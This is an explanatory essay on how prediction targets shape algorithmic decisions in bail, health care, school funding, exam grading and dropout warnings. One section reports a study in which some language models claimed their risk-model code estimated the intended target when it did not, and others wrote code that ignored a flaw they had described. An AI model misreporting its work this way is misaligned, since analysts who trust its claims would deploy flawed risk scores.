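The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, gives separate scores for failure to appear, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Its failure-to-appear score does not distinguish a defendant likely to leave the country from one likely to mix up the date. An influential study of bail decisions in New York also used missed court dates as its target.

Court practice also affects the label. Judges often issue a bench warrant, an order for the person's arrest, when someone misses a court date, but they can decline if the person has a good enough reason, such as having COVID. A dataset of warrants will therefore leave out some excused absences that a dataset of missed dates includes.

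Experiments with court reminders give some idea of how many absences are accidental. *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) studied people in New York City who had received a summons for a minor offence, such as disorderly conduct or carrying an open container of alcohol. About 40 percent of them missed court. The court date was near the bottom of the summons form, and the warning that missing it would lead to a warrant was only on the back.

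The researchers helped the city redesign the form, putting the date and place at the top and the warning in bold on the front. Police officers switched to the new form at different times, often after using up a pad of old ones, so the researchers could compare people who received a summons just before an officer switched with people who received one just after. The new form reduced missed court dates by about 13 percent, or 6.2 percentage points from a baseline of 47 percent.

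They then ran a randomized trial with 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Some received no texts, and 37.9 percent of them missed court. The rest received three texts in the week before their court date. Texts of any kind reduced the share who missed court by 8 percentage points, or 21 percent. The most effective set, which combined a warning about the warrant with advice on planning the trip, reduced it by 9.9 points.

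Texts that only helped people to plan, without mentioning a warrant, reduced absences by 6 points. In 2017, New York also made many minor offences eligible for civil summonses, which removed the threat of a warrant, and absences for those offences did not rise significantly. Both findings suggest that many people who missed court had not weighed the consequences and decided to stay away, though the texts may also have frightened some people who had meant to skip court.

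This argument is easier to make for minor summonses, because few people would flee the city over a charge such as having an open container of alcohol. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) tested reminders in more serious cases, including felonies. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, to receive automated texts or not. The texts went out seven days, three days and one day before each court date and cost about 60 cents per case.

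| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| At least one warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed because of a missed court date | 6.2% | 4.8% |

The texts again reduced warrants at the first court date by about a fifth, even though these clients already had lawyers who could remind them.

Other trials have had less consistent results. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues list five earlier text-message experiments, two of which found clear reductions. One was the New York trial. In the other, which had 30,870 defendants, missed arraignments fell by 39 percent. Two more found smaller reductions that could have been due to chance. The smallest trial, with 946 defendants, found slightly more warrants among people who received texts, which could also have been due to chance. Several of the trials were probably too small to detect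 a moderate effect.

Text message reminders prevented roughly one in five absences in New York and Santa Clara. Those absences were almost certainly not flight, because a text message is unlikely to bring back someone who has left the state. The share of absences that aren't flight is probably higher, since a reminder doesn't provide childcare, transport or a day off work. But the trials don't show how much higher, and some of the remaining absences are surely deliberate.

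The trials also show that the label depends partly on the court. The same defendant was less likely to miss court after New York redesigned its form, so a score trained on records from the old form would have overstated that person's risk under the new one. The size of the error might have varied with neighbourhood wealth. In an exploratory analysis, Fishbane and colleagues found that 53 percent of people from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods missed court, compared with 37 percent from the wealthiest fifth. Texts reduced absences by 12.5 percentage points in the poorest fifth and by an average of 6.4 points elsewhere. Poor defendants would therefore have appeared to be a higher flight risk partly because they had a greater need for reminders.

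### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Hospitals and insurers run care management programmes that give extra help to patients with complicated medical needs. Places are limited, so many use software to find the patients who need the help most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used commercial product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Outside researchers can rarely examine how such software works, but this team had access to its inputs, scores and target, and to the patients' later health records.

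The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The health system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help. The team compared scores with health for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

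Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients the software rated very high risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Laboratory tests and clinic measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more severe anaemia. These differences were clinically important. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the gap in blood sugar control corresponds to a 30 percent difference in the risk of death.

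To see how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the simulated share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

The software nevertheless did what its developers had trained it to do, which was to predict costs. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs equally well for both groups would have found little wrong.

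The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and discrimination may also reduce the care that Black patients receive. Whatever the cause, an accurate forecast of costs will underestimate the needs of people who get too little care.

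The researchers then trained three new models the same way, on the same kinds of inputs and again without race, but with different labels. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. All three predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. They differed most in predicting total cost, where the model trained on chronic conditions found somewhat fewer of the most expensive patients. The top 3 percent of patients ranked by predicted cost accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, compared with 12.1 percent for the top 3 percent ranked by predicted chronic conditions.

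The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. According to David Autor's lecture slides *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), the researchers and the manufacturer then kept the software's inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined health and cost. This one change cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. But the new index includes a prediction of health, so it was likely to do better on a measure of health, and the figure comes from rescoring patients rather than from observing who received better care.

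Counts of chronic conditions also have measurement error, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If Black patients have less access to care, their counts will tend to be too low, and the real gap in health could be wider than the study found.

An organization that can't get a health label may still reduce the bias by removing inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the same data to train two models to predict costs. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic information. They counted how many of each model's selected patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Past spending helped to predict future spending, but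 it also reflected unequal access to care.

One objection to this account is that the buyers may have wanted to save money, in which case the software measured what they cared about and any fault lay in their goal. To an insurer that cares only about its spending, a sick patient who seldom gets treatment isn't expensive. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programmes aimed at least partly to reduce costs, and that predicting costs was therefore a reasonable choice. It was also the industry's standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted costs.

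However, total cost is a doubtful target even for a buyer who only wants to save money. Care management programmes save money mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. They can save little on a patient whose large bills nobody can prevent, so avoidable cost would be a better target.

Avoidable cost isn't a measure of need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a study that proposes a statistical test for choosing labels, found that high-risk Black and White patients differed significantly when the label was either kind of cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. A buyer could therefore choose a better target for saving money and still pass over sicker Black patients. The manufacturer's combined index doesn't avoid this problem, because someone has to decide how to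 weight illness against cost.

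## Future grades and graduation as stand-ins for educational purpose

Gert Biesta argues in *Risking Ourselves in Education* (2020) that education is unusual in having three kinds of purpose. A perfect measure of learning would do less for a school than a perfect measure of illness would do for a hospital choosing patients for extra care. Medicine has one broad aim, health, so the measure of illness would give the hospital most of what it needs.

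### What education is for

Biesta uses *qualification* to mean giving students knowledge and skills, and *socialization* to mean introducing them to cultures, traditions and practices. Schools socialize students even when they don't intend to, because any choice of what to teach presents some things as valuable. *Subjectification*, Biesta's word for the formation of the person, means helping young people lead their own lives, knowing that they can agree or refuse, instead of being the object of what other people want from them.

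Biesta illustrates subjectification with a story about Homer Lane, who ran a school in Dorset from 1913 to 1918 for young people, most of whom had criminal convictions. A sixteen-year-old called Jason said he would like to smash the school's teacups, so Lane gave him a poker. Jason smashed some, then said he had done it only because Lane had dared him. Lane put his watch in Jason's hand and dared him to smash that. Jason hesitated, put the watch down, and the next morning asked for work in the carpentry shop to pay for the cups. Lane had not taught him anything an exam could test, and a record of good behaviour would not have captured what mattered to Biesta, which was that Jason was free to smash the watch.

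Transcripts mostly record qualification. The other two purposes leave few traces in an institution's database, and those traces can mislead. A student who decides after careful thought to leave a degree and become a carpenter may be exercising the freedom Biesta has in mind, but a model trained on graduation records counts that student as a failure. Biesta also complains that people talk about "learning" without saying what students should learn or why, and that measurable learning outcomes then fill the gap. Choosing a prediction target can have the same effect. A university that forecasts grades can end up treating them as what it wants from its students, even if nobody there has discussed what that should be.

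Some people reject this account and think schools should stick to knowledge and skills, which would make grades a more reasonable target. Others accept that education has several aims but doubt that one system can serve them all, a view Biesta attributes to the educational theorist Zvi Lamm. *Rethinking Subjectification* (Thompson, 2024) explores the tension between Biesta's purposes and the function education has had historically. If the aims conflict, adding more outcomes to the target won't resolve the conflict, because someone still has to decide which aim to prioritize.

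Selective universities describe their aims broadly. Harvard College's stated mission is to educate citizens and citizen-leaders. Yale's admissions office says that two questions guide it: who is likely to make the most of Yale's resources, and who will contribute most to the Yale community. A forecast of an applicant's grades helps answer the first question but has almost no bearing on the second.

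### Grade average as a target

Even as a measure of qualification, a grade average mixes what students learned with how strictly their teachers marked. Suppose a university ranks two applicants by predicted GPA, and they plan to study different subjects:

| Applicant | Predicted GPA | Average GPA in the subject | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.7 | 3.6 | +0.1 |
| B | 3.4 | 3.1 | +0.3 |

The university would prefer A, who is forecast to be only slightly above average among students of an easily graded subject, to B, who is forecast to be well above average in a strictly graded one. If the subjects differ only in how strictly they are graded, B is the stronger applicant.

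That "if" matters, because the subject with the higher average might attract better students. Let *s* be the share of the 0.5-point difference between the subjects that comes from lenient grading. A's corrected lead is then:

0.3 − 0.5 × *s*

B overtakes A only if *s* is more than 0.6. Transcripts don't record *s*, but the university could estimate it by comparing the grades that the same students earned in both subjects. There may be few students who took courses in both.

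Christopher Berry and Paul Sackett (2009) analysed more than five million college grades earned by 168,000 students. SAT scores and high school grades accounted for 30 to 40 percent less of the variation in students' grade averages than in their individual course grades, because the averages hid differences in the difficulty of the courses students chose. A developer could therefore improve the target by predicting performance in particular courses, which would also make the admission measures appear more predictive.

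Selective labels add a further difficulty. The applicants a university admits with weak test scores usually have something else in their favour, such as an impressive research project, so they may do better than rejected applicants with the same scores would have done. If the model's inputs don't include the project, the model will overestimate how well other applicants with weak scores would do.

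Neither correction would make GPA reflect what a student does for others. If a student starts a debating society or explains chemistry to a roommate, the benefits show up in other people's records, if at all. When a teacher awards a fixed number of top grades, helping a classmate can even lower the helper's grade.

### What grades and test scores do predict

The best defence of academic targets is that they are informative, often more so than the alternatives. John Friedman, Bruce Sacerdote and Michele Tine (2024) studied students at several of the most selective American colleges. After adjusting for background, students with the top SAT score of 1600 earned first-year averages 0.43 points higher than those with 1200. The difference between students with high school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1. Richer and poorer students with the same test scores earned similar college grades,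 so the scores did not simply overstate how well richer students would do.

The University of Texas at Austin reported a larger gap when it reinstated its test requirement in 2024. Students who had submitted scores earned first-semester grade averages 0.86 points higher than students who had not, after adjustment for high school class rank and other factors. This gap is weaker evidence about the test itself, because applicants chose whether to send their scores and the two groups probably differed in other ways.

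First-year grades would be a poor thing to select for if they were unrelated to later outcomes. In a study of admissions at highly selective private colleges, Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman (2023) found that test scores and admissions officers' academic ratings predicted success after college, including high earnings and places at elite graduate schools. High ratings for non-academic qualities, which favoured applicants from rich families, did not predict this success. A broader assessment therefore does not necessarily serve a broader goal, and a committee that says it is looking for future leaders may in practice favour applicants whose families can afford expensive hobbies.

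But elite graduate schools and top salaries are measures of individual advancement. The study didn't measure whether applicants made college better for their classmates, or later became good citizens or parents, so it doesn't show that the non-academic ratings failed to identify people who did. The evidence supports using academic forecasts to judge whether an applicant can cope with the work, since a student who fails every course will probably get little else from university. It is weaker support for choosing between two well-prepared applicants based on a small difference in predicted GPA.

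### Nevada's "at-risk" pupils

Graduation seems a better target than grades because it matters more to a student's future and depends less directly on one teacher's marking. Nevada has used graduation to decide which students bring their schools extra money.

Nevada used to count every pupil who qualified for free or reduced-price school meals as "at risk". Lieberman (2024) explains in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* that this measure had become less useful because federal rules let many schools offer such meals to everyone. In 2023 legislators redefined the group as the fifth of pupils "most in need of additional services and assistance to graduate", as quoted in the Nevada Department of Education's *The Use of GRAD Score to Identify At-Risk Weighted Funding*.

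The state identifies that fifth using the Graduation Related Analytic Data (GRAD) score, made by Infinite Campus, whose software Nevada's schools already used for their records. A machine learning model estimates each pupil's chance of graduating on time from about 75 factors, which Lieberman says include test scores, household size, behaviour incidents, and how often pupils and parents log in to check grades. Scores run from 50 to 150, and the cut-off in the first year was 72. A school receives an extra 35 percent of the state's base funding for each pupil at or below the cut-off, unless it already receives extra money for that pupil as an English learner or through special education.

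The Nevada Department of Education published the numbers of funded pupils and the total paid for them. Dividing one by the other gives the amount per pupil:

| School year | Measure | At-risk pupils | Total funding | Per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | School meals | 271,618 | $66.9 million | $246 |
| 2023-24 | GRAD score | 63,049 | $197.8 million | $3,138 |
| 2024-25 | GRAD score | 60,727 | $200.1 million | $3,294 |

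The number of at-risk pupils fell by 77 percent in a year, while the money for them nearly tripled. Megan Peterson, a deputy superintendent at the state education department, told Lieberman that $200 isn't enough for a school to provide any services to a pupil. That is a serious argument for concentrating the money on fewer pupils, but the state could have chosen the poorest pupils instead.

Some schools lost much of their at-risk funding. At Mater Academy of Nevada, a group of charter schools, the department's count of at-risk pupils fell from 1,951 to 45, and the funding fell from about $470,000 to $141,000. Renee Fairless, who runs the schools, was considering cuts to after-school tutoring. Nearly all the pupils there are poor, learning English, or both. Fairless described pupils emptying the baskets of fruit and muffins that staff put out.

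Under the new definition, a school gets no at-risk money for a hungry pupil who is likely to graduate. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, an article by a group that campaigns for more school funding, gives the example of a homeless pupil whom a principal had worked hard to keep on track and who did not qualify. Paul Johnson, the finance chief of a small rural district, asked Lieberman whether schools are supposed to reduce only the risk of not graduating, or also social, emotional and behavioural problems, which is a question that better data about graduation can't answer. As *When is automated decision making legitimate?* warns, people can confuse an objection to the goal with an objection to the target, and critics in Nevada were raising both objections.

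*Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state, gives the fullest account of which pupils the score picks out. The score identifies 46 percent of Black pupils, 23 percent of Hispanic pupils and 9 percent of White pupils as at risk, along with 54 percent of children in foster care. Many of the pupils it identifies struggle at school. In English, 60 percent of at-risk pupils scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26 percent of the others. Tanner and colleagues conclude that using the score directs money more precisely than funding everyone in a broad group, such as all foster children.

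New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* disputes this, calling the policy neither transparent nor better targeted. Tanner and colleagues' conclusion holds if the goal is to raise graduation rates and if the algorithm is accurate, which they assume. Infinite Campus has given the state figures showing that its predictions are right about 95 percent of the time. But roughly 19 percent of Nevada's pupils fail to graduate on time, so predicting that every pupil will graduate on time would be right about 81 percent of the time. Accuracy also differs between pupils, which an overall figure doesn't show. The company's founder, Charlie Kratsch, told Lieberman that predictions are less reliable for third graders than for ninth graders, because schools have recorded less about the younger children.

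Even an accurate forecast of graduation would not show how much it costs to help each pupil, which a funding formula needs to take into account. David Knight, a specialist in education finance at the University of Washington, told Lieberman that no research shows how much more it costs to educate a pupil with a score of 72 than one with another score. Knight would have preferred the funding to taper as scores rise, rather than drop, as it does now, from the full amount for a pupil at 72 to nothing for a pupil at 73.

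The law limits the share of pupils counted as at risk to one fifth, and officials were pleased that this was close to the 19 percent who don't graduate on time. Mark Mathers, the finance chief of the Washoe County schools, found the match worrying. He said that if a fifth of pupils are at risk and a fifth still fail to graduate, the schools have done nothing to help them. The 19 percent also leaves out pupils who graduate only because their school supports them, and who might not graduate if that support stopped.

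The cut-off also makes the list of funded pupils unstable. Tanner and colleagues compared the pupils who counted as at risk in October 2022 with those who counted a year later. The total fell by less than 4 percent, but 47 percent of the original pupils had dropped off the list. More than half had moved above the cut-off, and most of the rest had left Nevada's public schools. If the state had used *direct certification*, which identifies pupils from their families' participation in public assistance programmes, 28 percent would have dropped off. In Washoe County, the number of at-risk pupils fell by 36 percent, compared with 7 percent under direct certification.

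Some of this movement is probably chance, since a small change in a pupil's record can move a score across the line. Some may reflect real improvement, in which case the school loses money for a pupil it has helped. Schools also find it hard to respond to a score they don't understand. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* describes an evaluation in which some principals said they didn't know what the 75 factors were. They might therefore not have recorded facts that would have qualified their pupils.

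Nevada has spent more than two years reconsidering the policy without replacing it. In March 2024 its Commission on School Funding voted in favor of removing the one-fifth limit, which requires a change in the law. The limit was still in law in May 2026, when the commission's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed it among four possible subjects for the single bill the commission may request. The minutes of the Nevada State Board of Education's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025) show that the subcommittee considered combining poverty records with test results. The subcommittee's chair still wanted a definition that covered about 20 percent of pupils. Educate Nevada Now reported that Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, had lost $36 million in at-risk funding in the latest school year. In April 2026 a working group of the commission was still waiting for data on what the money had achieved.

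### England's 2020 exam grades

Nevada's score at least describes individual pupils. In England in 2020, the government mainly aimed to keep the national distribution of grades steady, and students received grades that fitted that distribution.

The government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved in each subject and to rank the students taking that subject at their school. Ministers had told Ofqual to keep results similar to those of earlier years, as far as possible, but the teachers' estimates were higher. About 38 percent of their grades for A levels, the exams that decide most university places, were an A or A*, the top two grades, compared with about 25 percent in 2019.

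Ofqual's solution was a statistical formula with no machine learning, though its designers faced the same choice of what to aim for. For each grade in each subject at a school, it calculated the share of students who should receive that grade:

*P* = *C* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

*C* is the share of the school's students who had earned the grade over the previous three years. The term in brackets adjusts for the ability of the new students. *q* is the share of new students expected to earn the grade, based on their earlier exam results and national patterns, and *p* is the same figure for the school's previous students. *r* is the proportion of new students whose earlier results Ofqual could find. Ofqual then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

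Suppose nobody at a school had earned an A* in physics in three years. If *q* is 3 percent, *p* is 2 percent and *r* is 1, the formula allots an A* to 1 percent of the new students, or 0.2 students in a class of 20. The best physicist in the class would have had little chance of an A*, however good their work. A high estimated grade from their teachers would not have helped, because for groups of more than about 15 students the formula used the teachers' ranking but not their estimated grades.

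In small groups, where past results were too few to be reliable, Ofqual gave weight to teachers' generous estimates. Small groups are more common in private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives, state schools that don't select by ability.

The formula worked fairly well by the standard ministers had set. About 28 percent of the A-level grades Ofqual released on 13 August were an A or A*. There was also a reasonable case for holding the distribution steady, because a sharp rise in grades is unfair to students who took exams the year before, and unmoderated estimates favour students whose teachers are optimistic. But Ofqual had lowered 39 percent of the teachers' grades, and students could not use their own work to show that their school's past results were a bad guide to them. An A level is supposed to certify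 what a particular person knows, and the formula could produce the right national distribution while giving many students the wrong grade.

Students protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual agreed to give each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. Universities had already rejected some of these students, so the government lifted its limits on university student numbers. Ofqual's chief regulator resigned later that month. Teachers decided the grades again in 2021, without a similar formula to limit them, and the share of A and A* grades rose to about 44 percent. Exams returned in 2022, but results did not come back close to the 2019 level until 2023.

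## Predicting an outcome versus knowing whether to act

A school cannot determine which students to help from graduation records alone, even perfect ones. The records show what happened after the school had decided whether to help each student, so a forecast built on them predicts how students would do under those past decisions. To choose whom to help now, the school needs to know how each student would do without help and how much better they would do with it.

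### The outcome without help

Statisticians write Y(0) for the outcome a person would have without an intervention and Y(1) for the outcome with it. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so the recorded outcome, Y, equals Y(1) for people who received the intervention and Y(0) for everyone else. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among people who share X, the facts an agency knows about them beforehand. To decide whether it can safely leave someone alone, the agency needs E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome those people would have if none of them received the intervention.

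Ranking cases by predicted outcome can reverse the order given by ranking them by whether to act. Suppose a child protection agency deals with two groups of families, and its caseworkers have long recognized that the first group is in danger.

| Group | Risk of harm without help | Risk with help | Share helped | Risk in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 10% | 90% | 13% |
| Second | 15% | 15% | 50% | 15% |

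The 13 percent is a weighted average (0.9 × 10 percent + 0.1 × 40 percent). A model trained on these records ranks the second group as riskier. If the agency followed that ranking and moved its caseworkers to the second group, harm in the first group would rise towards 40 percent, and the second group would be no safer. Testing the model on more records won't reveal this problem, known as decision dependency, because caseworkers helped the families in those records too. The model would be suitable for a different job, such as forecasting next year's caseload if the agency changes nothing.

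One repair is to train the model only on families that received no help. Let T be 1 for people who received help and 0 for those who didn't. Then, under some assumptions,

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

Of every 100 families in the first group, 10 received no help and 4 of those came to harm, which gives the correct rate of 40 percent. Alternatively, the developer can weight each unhelped family by 1 / P(T = 0 | X) and every other family by zero. Each unhelped family in the first group then counts as ten, so the 4 cases of harm count as 40 in every 100 families.

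Both versions depend on the same assumptions:

- *Conditional ignorability*: among people with the same recorded facts, the decision to help was unrelated to how they would have fared without help.
- *Overlap*: some people with each combination of facts went without help.
- *Consistency*: the recorded outcome of a person who received no help is the outcome they would have if the agency left them alone.
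- *No interference*: helping one person doesn't change another's outcome.

Conditional ignorability is usually the hardest assumption to believe. Suppose caseworkers left some families in the first group alone because a grandmother had moved in, and those families had a risk of only 20 percent. If the database doesn't record that she moved in, the repaired model will estimate the whole group's risk at 20 percent instead of 40. Agencies employ caseworkers partly to notice such things. The selective labels in bail records have the same problem.

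### Whether language models notice

A developer who knows about decision dependency can try this repair, but one who leaves the modelling to an AI system may never hear of it. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for a risk model in three settings: screening calls to a child welfare hotline, enrolling patients in care management, and offering job training. In each setting, the useful prediction was what would happen without the intervention. Every prompt described the task and the data and included ten example rows. The researchers varied the amount of guidance across seven versions of the prompt and collected 840 responses from each model, 9,240 in all. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the 11 models, then judged whether the code in each response used an acceptable procedure. One of the researchers scored a sample of 105 responses from the newer models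 by hand and agreed with Claude on 104.

The table gives the share of responses whose code estimated the outcome without help, for three of the seven prompts.

| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Six older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| How help affects outcomes and how staff will use the forecasts, in plain words | Six older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
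| The same | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Formal target, assumption and procedure | Six older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| The same | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The employment data come from a well-known job-training study in research on cause and effect, so the models may have done better there because the study was in their training data. That makes the 2 percent in health care a more worrying sign of how they would perform on unfamiliar data.

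The newer models often described the problem and then wrote code that did not account for it. With no guidance, this happened in 57 percent of child welfare responses, 40 percent of health care responses and 14 percent of employment responses. In 63 of the 86 child welfare cases, the response warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. An analyst who ran the code without reading the explanation would not have learned of the flaw. The older models were more misleading. When the prompt described the setting in plain words, about 8 percent of their responses claimed to estimate the intended target although the code or the explanation was wrong.

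The models given no guidance followed their prompt, which was to predict a recorded column. But an analyst who has never heard of decision dependency will write that kind of prompt. At least with the newer models, adding a few plain sentences about what the help does and how staff will use the forecast was nearly always enough to fix the problem.

Correct code can still rest on unexamined assumptions. When the prompt told the models to train only on people who had received no help, almost all of them did. Yet only 2 percent of the older models' responses with correct code, and 21 percent of the newer models', stated any assumption that the method needs. Changing the training data also doesn't fix other faults in the target. In the health care setting, for example, the corrected model still predicts cost rather than illness.

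### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance of graduating from high school on time. It labels about 11 percent of pupils high risk and 6 percent moderate risk. High school counsellors use the labels mainly to decide which new ninth graders to look at first.

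Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the forecasts for about 215,000 eighth graders. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate and fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high. The AU-ROC was 0.80. The ranking was less reliable across racial groups. Among pupils who actually had an 80 percent chance of graduating, the system gave White pupils a score of about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. A counsellor starting with the lowest scores would therefore have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk.

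It is harder to tell whether the warnings raised graduation rates. Comparing pupils labelled high risk with the rest would not show this, because the high-risk pupils were in more trouble to begin with. Perdomo and colleagues instead compared pupils just on either side of the system's fixed cut-off. These pupils were nearly identical, but some were labelled high risk and others moderate risk, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off should be the effect of the label. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity design*.

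| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

This doesn't prove that the system failed. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in Wisconsin and one at the 85th. But the second estimate comes from only 1,888 pupils close to the cut-off, and the data are also compatible with no effect. The study also measured the effect of a label, not of tutoring or counselling. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first but didn't require it, and the help schools offered varied.

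Randomized trials elsewhere have found little benefit from warnings alone. Perdomo and colleagues describe one in which about half of 73 Midwestern schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, with no effect on the other outcomes, such as suspensions and low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. In contrast, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation by 7 percentage points. That programme also used a set way of advising students, so the result doesn't show how much the forecasts contributed.

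Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether Wisconsin needed forecasts for individual pupils. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as budgets and average test scores. Among the 11 percent of pupils each model rated most at risk, 61 percent graduated on time under the full model and 68 percent under the school-level one, so the full model was better at finding future dropouts. But if the available help adds 5 percentage points to the chance of graduating for any pupil whose chance isn't already close to 100 percent, giving it to either group would produce the same number of extra graduates.

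Targeting schools also allows remedies that no individual score can trigger, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach is a much more actionable way to improve graduation. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of the state's dropouts. The main drawback of a school-level model is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful schools. The approach works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated by income, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of somewhere like New York City.

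This argument's weak point is its assumption that help benefits everyone equally. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the label's effect differed between the groups they checked, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out large differences. If some pupils gain much more than others, neither model identifies them, because both only predict who will drop out.

### Highest risk or largest gain

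The benefit of help is the difference between the two possible outcomes. When Y is something bad, such as harm, the expected reduction for people with facts X is

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

In the child protection example, help reduces risk by 30 percentage points in the first group and not at all in the second. Ranking families by their risk without help happens to put these two groups in the right order. But suppose a third group has a risk of 60 percent without help and 58 percent with it. These families would go to the top of the list, even though the agency would prevent 15 times as much harm by spending the same effort on the first group.

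Agencies usually rank people by risk rather than expected benefit, partly because they can estimate risk from records that predate a programme. To estimate benefit, they need to compare similar people who did and didn't receive help, ideally in a randomized trial. Many agencies also assume that the people at highest risk have the most to gain.

A trial at the City University of New York shows how that assumption can fail. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses the trial, which involved more than 53,000 community college students who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. Text and email reminders raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37 to 43 percent in 2017, and from 38 to 50 percent in 2018. The paper then uses the 2017 results to estimate what would have happened if the university could have reminded only half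 the students.

Reminding the students least likely to file did very poorly. The best policy gave priority to students with middling chances and achieved about 75 percent of the benefit of reminding everyone, whereas reminding a random half would achieve 50 percent. If a reminder multiplies the odds of filing by 1.5, a 50 percent chance rises to 60 percent, but a 5 percent chance rises only to about 7 percent, and a 95 percent chance to just under 97 percent. A reminder helps people who are close to acting, and many of those least likely to file had larger obstacles. For example, students who had already left college gained less from the messages.

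Forecasts of risk were still useful in this experiment as an input to the best policy, which put each student's predicted chance of filing into a simple model of how reminders work. A more flexible method, which estimated the benefit of a reminder directly from students' characteristics, did worse, achieving about 68 percent of the full gain. Benefits are hard to estimate even with data on tens of thousands of people, because each person's outcome can be observed with a reminder or without one, but not both.

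*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reports the same difficulty in five other randomized trials, which tested grants to very poor households in India, job training, smaller classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In four of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit more on average, though with wide uncertainty. In the job-training trial, risk made no difference. Ranking people by estimated benefit clearly beat ranking them by risk only in the Tennessee trial. In the others, the data were too sparse or too uninformative to show who would benefit.

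Sharma and Wilder then simulated much better estimates of benefit by letting the ranking draw on people's actual results. Ranking by benefit now outperformed ranking by risk in every trial, and usually still did after the researchers deliberately biased the estimates. No agency can see results in advance, so this is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The simulation suggests that agencies lose something by ranking on risk, but many don't yet have the data to do better.

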